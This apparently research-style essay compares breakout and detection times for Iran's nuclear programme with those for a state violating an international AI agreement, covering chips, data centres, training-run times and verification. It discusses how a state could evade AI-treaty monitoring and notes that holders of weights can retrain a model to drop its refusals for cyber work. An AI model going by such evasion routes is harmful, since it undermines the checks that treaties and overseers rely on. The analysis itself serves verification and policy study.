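In a simple game of this kind, the inspector can make one visit during the year and then takes a full inventory on 31 December. Both always find a diversion that has already begun. If everyone knows that the visit will come at the end of June, the violator can go undetected for six months. The inspector can do better by choosing the date at random, provided the violator must commit to a starting date in advance. If t is the fraction of the year that has passed, the best rule is to choose the date with probability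 density 1/(1 − t), for t up to about 0.63. The expected delay before detection is then at most 1/e of a year, or about 4.4 months.

But a plant's operators notice when inspectors arrive. A violator that can wait for the visit could toss a coin to decide whether to start on 1 January or the day after the visit. If the visit comes after m months, the violator has m months before the next inspection in the first case and 12 − m in the second, so the average is six months whatever date the inspector picks. Choosing the date at random no longer helps the inspector, because after the visit the violator knows that nobody will come back before December.

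Inspectors can avoid leaving a safe period after each visit by making another visit possible the next day. Suppose a store holds material with a ten-day conversion time, and the agency can make about one visit a month. On a fixed schedule, a violator that starts just after a visit finishes about 20 days before the next one. If inspectors instead have a 1-in-30 chance of coming on any given day, the chance that they come within ten days is 1 − (29/30)¹⁰, or about 29 per cent, however recently they last visited. However, there is also a 36 per cent chance that they do not come for a whole month.

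The agency already carries out some inspections at short notice and on random dates, especially at plants that make reactor fuel. Operators there send frequent updates on their stocks, which inspectors can check when they arrive. For routine inspections, a state normally gets at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice for others.

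### Goals that exceed the lead time

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, accepted the 7-to-10-day conversion time for metal, partly because Los Alamos had worked about that fast in 1945. He was puzzled that the agency allowed itself a month to detect a diversion, since a prepared state could finish its components almost three weeks before that deadline.

Even meeting a ten-day goal would give almost no warning, because under that goal detection could take as long as conversion. Cochran doubted that the agency's staff could report to its governing board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before the state had its weapon. Safeguards are officially meant in part to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, and the goals make more sense as a way to create that risk than as a way to stop a state that has decided to accept it. The goals are also based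 on the worst case, and there would be more time if the state had not yet built and tested everything else the weapon needs.

Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, found that specialists held a wide range of views about how to define timeliness and how much of it the agency needed. Many member states had come to care more about assurance that nobody was diverting material than about deterring diversion through early detection.

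Cochran added that tight budgets and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, describe a harder problem at plants that handle material in bulk, as powders and liquids. The agency's advisers recommended a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with false alarms in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, but measurement errors make this impossible at a large plant. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, inspectors have to ignore apparent losses below about 1.6σ to limit false alarms, and can be 95 per cent sure of detecting a real loss only if it is at least about 3.3σ. For a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of used fuel a year with a 1 per cent measurement uncertainty, Kuperman and colleagues put the 3.3σ threshold at 246 kilograms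 of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

The agency responded by adopting a looser standard based on what its instruments could detect. It also uses cameras and seals, although these can't cover every pipe and tank. More frequent physical inventories would help in theory, but a full one at a large plant takes about a week.

The agency's broader response is to assess each state as a whole. The older inspection rules assumed that any state might already have hidden plants ready to convert diverted material. Under the newer approach, analysts map every technically plausible way a particular state could get material for a bomb, then decide which steps to watch and how often. A state with used fuel but no reprocessing plant would have to build one in secret. If the agency is confident that the state has no such plant, it can inspect the fuel less often because the lead time is longer.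 The agency reaches this confidence only in states that have accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to places with no declared material.

Kuperman and colleagues welcome the search for hidden plants but object to relaxing inspections at declared ones in return. Relaxing them is safe only if the agency can find every secret plant and rule out that the state has sent the material abroad for processing, and they doubt it can do either. The state-level method is better reasoned than a rule that treats every country as equally prepared, but one missed plant can shorten a supposedly long lead time to weeks. The agency turned to this method after finding undeclared material and activities in countries it was already inspecting.

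### An agreement to keep Iran a year away

Iran had both declared enrichment plants and a history of hiding them. Its plant at Natanz became public in 2002, and its plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain, in 2009. In July 2015, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran had been two to three months away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, and that the limits would extend this to at least a year.

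This breakout time depends on how much enrichment remains to be done and how fast the centrifuges can do it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and most of the work goes into the early stages, so uranium enriched for power stations has already had about two thirds of the work needed for a bomb. The agreement therefore restricted both Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. For ten years, Iran could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of an old type, about half the number it had been running. For 15 years, it could enrich no further than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the form its centrifuges use. The 300-kilogram limit cut its stock by about 98 per cent.

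A rough calculation shows why the negotiators wanted both limits. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that a plant doing 5,000 standard units of enrichment work a year could produce enough enriched uranium for about one bomb in that time, starting from natural uranium. The table assumes that each old centrifuge does 0.9 units a year and that starting with a large low-enriched stock saves two thirds of the work.

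| Case | Work remaining (units) | Centrifuges | Time to material for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,700 | 10,000 | 2.3 months |
| Limit on centrifuges only | 1,700 | 5,060 | 4.5 months |
| Limit on stock only | 5,000 | 10,000 | 6.7 months |
| Both limits | 5,000 | 5,060 | 13.2 months |

Removing the stock gains more time than removing half the machines, and the two effects multiply. The calculation leaves out the small permitted stock, which would lower the last two figures, and the time needed to rearrange the plants, which would raise all four. Its results are still close to the official estimates.

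The agreement also gave inspectors more opportunities to find a breach. They could visit Natanz daily, and they monitored uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a disputes procedure would settle the matter within 24 days. Another procedure could restore United Nations sanctions within about 65 days.

If inspectors took 30 days to notice a problem and both procedures ran to their limits, sanctions would return after 119 days. That is longer than the old breakout time of two to three months. With a one-year breakout time, about eight months would remain for the sanctions to work or for governments to try something else.

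### Enough material or a finished weapon

The one-year estimate did not include the weaponisation lead time, so Iran would have needed more than a year to make a bomb. Supporters of the agreement still had good reasons to concentrate on material. Enrichment needs large plants and a supply of uranium that inspectors can measure, while weapon work needs fewer people and could take place in ordinary-looking workshops. Once a state has moved a bomb's worth of material out of a declared plant, other governments may not know where to look, and a military response becomes much less certain.

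Some critics thought that the official figure made Iran look more dangerous than it was, since people often took "breakout time" to mean the time needed to build a bomb. Opponents of the agreement worried that the figure understated the danger, because it covered only the plants that inspectors knew about, and a secret plant could make it irrelevant. The limits were also temporary. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, when Iran would be able to use faster centrifuges.

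Opponents also suspected that Iran had already done much of the weapon work. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA concluded that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, but Israel and some experts contend that it secretly preserved important parts of that effort.

How much the weapon work adds to the lead time depends on whether it can overlap with producing the material. Suppose Iran needed 12 months to produce the material and 6 months for the weapon work. Doing one after the other would take 18 months, but doing both at once would take 12. The weapon work might then add nothing to the lead time, so it was prudent to plan around the time needed to produce the material.

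If producing the material takes one week and building the weapon still takes six months, the total is about six months however Iran organises the work. Nuclear inspectors are badly placed to see the activities that now take up nearly all of that time. The dispute over which time to measure therefore has no permanent answer. The time needed to produce material was the better measure while the limits held, but the time needed to build a weapon became more important once Iran had a large stock of highly enriched uranium.

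### From a year to a week or two

The agreement's first major breakdown came in May 2018, when President Trump withdrew the United States and restored sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year and then began to exceed them in stages. In February 2021 it stopped giving inspectors the additional access, and in April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, estimated that Iran needed one or two weeks to produce enough material for one bomb.

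Other governments had years of warning, because most of this expansion happened openly and the agency reported on it every few months, but they could not agree with Iran on how to reverse it. A one-year breakout time can give governments time to respond to a sudden breach, but they still need a way to respond to a gradual one and to keep the parties in the agreement.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency estimates that the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

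On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and they never went, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the 12-day campaign and struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

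### What the strikes did to the estimates

Ynet reports that before the strikes, American intelligence estimated Iran would need about three to six months to enrich the uranium and build a bomb, and that afterwards the estimate rose to about nine months to a year. These estimates cover the time to a finished weapon, so they are not comparable with the 2015 agreement's one-year limit, which covered only the time to produce the material for one.

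| Period | Time to material for one bomb | Time to a bomb | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 agreement | 2–3 months | Longer | Declared plants |
| While Iran observed the limits | At least 1 year | Longer | Declared plants, centrifuge workshops and uranium mines |
| 2024 to early June 2025 | 1–2 weeks | 3–6 months | Declared plants |
| After the strikes of June 2025 | Uncertain | 9–12 months | No access to the bombed sites |
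| May 2026 | Uncertain | 9–12 months | No access to the bombed sites |

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and two months later the estimate had not changed. American aircraft had concentrated on conventional forces, Iran's leaders and its arms industry, although Israel also hit several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. Fewer nuclear targets also remained that aircraft could easily destroy. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Ynet that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in underground sites too deep for American bombs to reach. Officials considered sending troops into the tunnels at Isfahan to seize it.

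Some experts and officials thought the war had achieved more than the estimate suggested. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, argued that Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists had made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. Secretary of State Marco Rubio pointed to the damage to Iran's air defences, which would make it easier to attack again if Iran tried to finish a weapon. Albright's argument is about Iran's lead time, and Rubio's is about other countries' response time. Both could be right even if the official estimate stayed the same.

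The estimate stayed at nine to twelve months for almost a year because analysts count from when Iran decides to build a bomb. If Iran had decided in late June 2025 and worked at the estimated pace, it would have finished between March and June 2026. American analysts evidently believed in May that Iran had not started, or at least had not made much progress, although they had no inspectors' measurements of the most important material.

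### Negotiations without inspections

A truce paused the fighting on 7 April 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the agency's director general said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But the memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route that Iran had obstructed. On 13 July the United States resumed the naval blockade of Iranian ports that it had begun in April and stopped for the memorandum.

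On 8 September the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council. Al-Sharif writes in *Trump's 'no war, no peace' strategy on Iran has run its course* that a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty then came before Iran's parliament, and that some supporters of withdrawal want Iran to change its policy on nuclear weapons at the same time. Withdrawal would remove the legal basis for most inspections and end the pledge they verify, that Iran will not acquire nuclear weapons.

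The agency told its members in a confidential report of 13 November that it did not know where the new Isfahan plant was, what condition it was in or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believed the plant was in the tunnels, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location remained unknown. The report urged Iran to consider gradual technical steps that would let inspectors return, according to *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول* in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

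Nakhoul and Irish (2026) reported in *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* that the American and Iranian governments were each acting as if time favoured them, while former American negotiators and European officials warned that fighting might resume before diplomacy had a chance. On 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer wanted a peace agreement in any form, according to the Russian magazine Эксперт (*Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*). The same day, a Qatari official described continuing efforts to revive the talks (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

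Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 4 December that Iran was still willing to talk, although it had been attacked three times during earlier negotiations. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới* lists a guarantee against further attacks among Iran's conditions. Iran would find such a guarantee hard to believe after the events of 2025 and 2026, just as its opponents would doubt an Iranian promise to stop short of a weapon.

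### More lead time but less detection

Bombing added between three and nine months to Iran's lead time, depending on which ends of the American estimates are right. It also ended inspections at the most important sites. As after the 1981 strike on Iraq, other governments gained warning time only if the detection delay grew by less than the lead time did.

Suppose Iran needed 4.5 months to build a bomb before the strikes and 10.5 months afterwards, the midpoint of each range. Before the strikes, inspectors visited the declared plants regularly, so they would probably have noticed within about a month if Iran had removed its enriched stock. That would have left about 3.5 months of warning. After the strikes, the warning time is 10.5 months minus the time it would take foreign intelligence agencies to discover the work and convince their governments. The strikes lengthened the warning time if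 that takes less than seven months, and shortened it if it takes more.

Nobody outside those agencies can say which is true. The bombing campaigns suggest that Israel and the United States knew a great deal about Iran's nuclear sites and scientists. But inspectors have been unable to confirm their belief that about half of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was at Isfahan. If the unvisited enrichment plant exists and works, or if Iran can equip it quickly, the estimate of nine to twelve months could be too long as well.

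Iran may also have more reason to build a bomb than before. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested in September that its case was growing as the war continued. Iraq's secret programme after the 1981 strike is a plausible precedent. Unlike Iraq, Iran has already enriched the uranium, so it would not have to start with the slowest step.

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is suspicious, and the agency's glossary lists denial of access as a possible sign of diversion. But Iran may also fear, as Iraq did in the 1990s, that inspectors would help its enemies find targets. Kuperman and colleagues record Iranian officials making this complaint as early as 2012, when the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation claimed that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. The bombing made that fear more credible, so refusal is now weaker evidence that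 Iran is building a weapon.

The 2015 agreement both extended Iran's lead time and shortened the detection delay, but it lasted only as long as the governments wanted it to. An air campaign doesn't need the target's consent, but it may have to be repeated, and each repetition gives the target another reason to hide what remains. It also leaves more work for any later agreement. In 2015 inspectors already knew how much declared material Iran had, whereas if they return now, they will first have to find the 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, some of which may lie under rubble. Even if they account for 90 per cent of it, the missing 44 kilograms would contain about one significant quantity.

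## How long it takes to break out of an AI agreement

Iran's breakout time depended on how many centrifuges it had and how much enriched uranium it started with. Under an agreement to limit AI, a violator's lead time would similarly depend on its compute and on the models it already had.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation these do. In a training run, the chips process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until it performs better. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

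Suppose an agreement limits the size of training runs, and a government decides to train a larger model anyway. It has to obtain chips, house them in a data centre with enough power, carry out the run, do further training and testing, and put the model to use. This could take anywhere from a few weeks to two years, depending on how many of these steps it can skip.

### Obtaining chips

A developer can rent a thousand or so chips within days, but larger projects take much longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay from a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives these estimates:

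| What the developer needs | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Tens of thousands of its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

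Estimates of breakout time are judgements based on a few known projects. Meta, for example, waited six months for an extra 10,000 chips. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in scale to add about a year.

A violator that already owns enough chips can skip this step. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that by late 2025 customers had received AI chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A training run on 100,000 H100s would use less than 1 per cent of that stock. The stock is also growing quickly, as the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that owners keep adding chips during a pause. If they do, fewer violators will need to buy any.

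China cannot buy AI chips freely abroad, so a change in American export policy could let a Chinese violator break out years sooner. Chinese developers depend partly on Huawei, which is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, calculates that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028.

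Smuggled chips could also shorten the time needed to break out. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, and Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the cost of a very large site in Memphis, Tennessee, at $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 for each H100-equivalent. At that price, $3 billion would pay for more than 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough to matter, although the trade gap is indirect evidence and older smuggled chips may have cost more for the same performance.

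### Building or converting a data centre

Finke bases the proposed four-month notice period on Epoch AI data, in which the fastest completed frontier data centre took around 4 months, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one is due to take 12. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

The 4-month case matches the 122 days xAI took to complete its Colossus data center in Memphis. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes Colossus as a converted factory, so xAI did not have to put up a building first. A violator in a hurry would probably also convert an existing building.

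Colossus 2 shows how fast a much larger site can grow. Workers began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025, and about 110,000 chips were running by mid-October. By June 2026 the site had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of power for computing. To get electricity quickly, xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the first 200 megawatts took six months, compared with about 15 months for rival clusters. Epoch AI's dates imply nearly eight months, so estimates differ even for a site that analysts watched closely.

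Most data center projects are slower. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the largest sites. Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026) reports that in most American markets the building alone takes 18 to 24 months, and the average wait for power is four years. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, took 20 months from land clearing to its first working building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, after 34 months.

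Satellite images show fairly well when construction started, but other parts of these figures involve judgement. Epoch AI normally assumes that a site starts working 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment arrives later. It reckons that its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The 12-month figure for a gigawatt is a planned time, and builders often take longer than planned.

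A violator with a working data centre can skip construction. It doesn't need one large site, since Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

### How long the training run takes

A simple formula gives the length of a training run:

training time = calculation required ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation).

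Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, after they have waited for data and for one another. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ operations, and the developer has 10,000 such chips at 40 per cent utilisation. Then

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

which is about 289 days. With 100,000 chips the run takes 29 days. For comparison, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, 25 times less.

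| H100-equivalents | Example | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A cluster small by 2026 standards | 289 days |
| 81,000 | Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 36 days |
| 100,000 | Colossus, September 2024 | 29 days |
| 1.1 million | Colossus 2, June 2026 | 2.6 days |

The last figure is optimistic, because a million chips would probably not reach 40 per cent utilisation on a single run. But the largest sites have grown so fast that the main run may now be one of the shortest steps. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024.

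A violator with few chips can compensate by training for longer, but only to a point. Epoch AI thinks training runs of more than a year are unlikely under current conditions. At 40 per cent utilisation, a developer would need about 8,000 chips to finish 10²⁶ operations in a year. A longer run also gives others more time to discover it.

The formula's inputs are inexact, and it leaves out the experiments that come before the final run. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If a violator had to use as much compute on experiments as on the final run, the time needed would double from 29 days to 58. A violator that followed a known recipe would need less time.

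### Better algorithms shorten the run

Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. A threefold gain in efficiency cuts the 289-day run to 96 days, as tripling the number of chips would, but the efficiency gain involves no hardware shipments that could be tracked.

Researchers disagree about how fast efficiency improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares four estimates. The table converts each to a yearly rate and applies one year of gains to the 289-day run.

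| What researchers estimated | Gain per year | Length of the run after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) | 90 days (43–188) |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | 107 days (46–162) |
| Compute needed to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5× (1.4–8×) | 115 days (36–207) |
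| Language-model innovations that help equally at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1× | 264 days |

The brackets show 90 per cent confidence intervals in the first row and 95 per cent intervals in the next two. The first row is about running models, so applying it to a training run is only illustrative. All four estimates are based on data, but each depends on choices about what to hold fixed, and Tadepalli's weighted average of about 2.5× a year also depends on a judgement about how far to trust each one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates gains in capability for the same training compute by comparing individual models. Its results vary sixteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own scale.

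Part of the disagreement is about scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the best-known innovations help large runs much more than small ones. In a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better hardware. At the scale of 2023's large models, the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale). Efficiency may therefore improve slowly for years and then jump. A violator working on a small scale to avoid notice would also benefit less from past advances than a large developer did.

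The choice of estimate matters more the longer an agreement lasts. If algorithms improve by 2.5× a year for three years, the 289-day run shrinks to about 18 days on the same 10,000 chips. If they improve by 1.1× a year, it still takes more than 200 days. Depending on the rate, an agreement that limited only hardware could keep most of its original lead time or lose nearly all of it.

### Finishing the model and adding up the steps

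After the main training run, developers usually train a model further so that it follows instructions, uses software tools and works through long problems. They also test it. They seldom publish how long this training and testing takes, so the two months in the table below is an assumption. A violator could drop most safety tests, but it would still have to test whether the model worked.

Putting the model to use adds little time, because the chips that trained it can also run it. Chips are also getting better at running models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

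The table adds up the time each step takes for a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips. It uses 18 months to build a new data centre and 4 months to convert an existing building.

| What the violator already has | Data centre (months) | Main run (months) | Further training and testing (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and a willing chip supplier | 18 | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| Chips and a suitable building | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
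| A working data centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A model that has finished its main run | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Chips add no time in the first row because they arrive during construction of the building. If the violator had to build its own chip factory instead, the total would be at least four years.

This applies the ABM Treaty's slowest-step rule to AI. The slow steps are building chip factories and data centres, and satellites can detect both. But the United States and China have already built many of them for commercial reasons, as the superpowers had built large radars for early warning. Unless an agreement removes some of that capacity or controls how its owners use it, the relevant lead time for either country is closer to 3 months than to 21.

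### How AI models differ from enriched uranium

An AI model can help researchers write code, run experiments and design its successor, whereas a stock of enriched uranium saves its owner work but doesn't help build better centrifuges. If half of a 12-month breach is research, and a model the agreement permits lets the staff do that research three times as fast, the lead time falls to 8 months. In the earlier timeline, that was too short for the response to arrive in time.

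The current size of this effect is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, but use may grow much faster than what the researchers achieve with the agents.

Tadepalli asks whether the effect could become self-sustaining, so that AI progress would keep accelerating even with no more chips or staff. In his model, this requires fast enough growth in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research each unit of compute produces. Without enough growth in research per unit of compute, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks, and without enough automation, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations, although he warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute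 that experiments need, which could slow the process. If the acceleration did become self-sustaining, a lead time measured before it began would greatly overstate how long a breakout would take afterwards.

Weights are also much easier to move than uranium. If each weight takes up one byte, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take a little over two hours to send at one gigabit a second. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds one copy can't tell from it how many others exist. A violator who stole or secretly kept the weights of a finished model would only need to find chips to run it.

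Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. This gives everyone a more advanced model to start from, including countries that never signed an agreement, and nobody can reliably withdraw the copies. In its 2025 review, Epoch AI concluded that frontier capabilities were likely to become widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

A developer can also get more from a model without retraining it, by letting it calculate for longer on each problem or by running many copies. Tadepalli cites an Epoch AI estimate that spending 10 to 100 times more compute on training can reduce the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. If the reverse also holds, using ten times more compute to run a model could substitute for 10 to 100 times more training compute. That is unlikely to be true for every task, but where it is, a developer could stay under a cap on training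 and still reach the larger model's performance in days. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent, because running centrifuges for longer produces more enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh.

### How far apart the competitors are

A violator that begins behind the leader has further to go. Finke, citing Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues similarly judge that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused as well, they think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

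Models with published weights are about as close behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them at cyber operations, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

The Epoch AI comparison uses measured test scores, but they cover only what the tests include. A lag is also different from the time a follower needs to catch up. A developer that is six months behind may be progressing largely by copying the leader, and its progress would slow if the leader stopped producing new work. Gan therefore assumes that a follower with a six-month lag would take 12 months to reach a leader that has halted. Both numbers are inputs taken from a scenario, so they aren't independent evidence.

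The gap in hardware is much wider than the gap in models. Horinger has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By the formula above, it could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks if Huawei's chips reached the same utilisation. A shortage of chips limits how many experiments China can run and how many users it can serve, but gives much weaker assurance that China could not complete one large forbidden run.

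### From a trained model to a weapon

The weaponisation lead time for AI begins once the violator has a trained model, and its length depends on the use. Cyber operations need the least conversion, because an attack on a computer network consists largely of code and commands, which the model already produces. The operator has to connect the model to suitable software tools and choose a target. If the developer trained the model to refuse such work, whoever holds the weights can retrain it to comply. For a team that already conducts cyber operations, these steps might take days or weeks. That range is a judgement, and breaking into a particular well-defended network could take much longer.

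Access to a capable model doesn't lead to widespread damage straight away. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic controls the model's weights and can restrict its use, and a poll of the public would miss an intrusion into a defence ministry or a power company's control system.

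Military use usually takes longer. An army that wants a model to help direct drones or missiles has to connect it to sensors and communications, make it run on hardware that works in the field, test it against jamming and deception, and train people to use it. For a new weapon this could easily take a year or more, though that is also a judgement. Putting a better model into planning or intelligence software that the forces already use could take only weeks. A country that has spent years building such software has shortened its weaponisation lead time without training any forbidden model, much as Soviet antibiotics factories had orders to make anthrax if war came.

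If the main danger is a model that can automate AI research, almost no weaponisation work remains once the model is finished. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone builds such a model, because a violator could use it to develop its successor the day it was ready. Iran's remaining lead time in 2025 was almost entirely weapon work, but for AI research and many cyber operations, nearly all of the lead time comes before the model is finished. Other governments would therefore have to find the breach and respond while the violator was still building or training.

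## Detecting a breach of an AI agreement in time

A government that breaks an AI agreement might need 21 months to finish a forbidden model if it starts with only money and a willing chip supplier, but 3 months if it already has a working data centre. If other governments need one month to respond, they have 20 months to detect the slower breach and 2 months to detect the faster one.

Building a secret facility and misusing a declared data centre leave different evidence. Outsiders may notice a government obtaining chips and preparing a building for a secret facility. A government that misuses a declared data centre skips these steps, so satellites and customs records would show nothing new. However, inspectors already know where the data centre is and may have instruments inside it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point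 out that a violator would choose the route least likely to be detected, so the whole system is only as strong as its weakest check.

Most proposals for checking both routes build on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model. Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory, and that developers keep records showing how their training produced those weights. Inspectors would check the saved copies against the records. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips.

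Later researchers have kept this framework but adapted it to changes in technology. Developers can now spread a training run over several sites, and some newer chips have security features that could help with verification. Large sites have also become much faster. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, but a site with a million chips could in principle complete 10²⁶ operations in under three days. An inspector who collected records monthly would probably arrive after the run had finished.

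### Finding hidden chips and data centres

Missing chips are likely to be the earliest sign of a secret facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors. Governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds that customs records could reveal a country importing far more chips than its declared data centres need. Missing chips or excess imports could appear months before training starts.

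Tracking new chips does not locate those already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, using public sources, so governments with inspectors and spies should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But even an inventory covering 99 per cent of chips would miss about 200,000, and half of those might be enough for 10²⁶ operations in a month.

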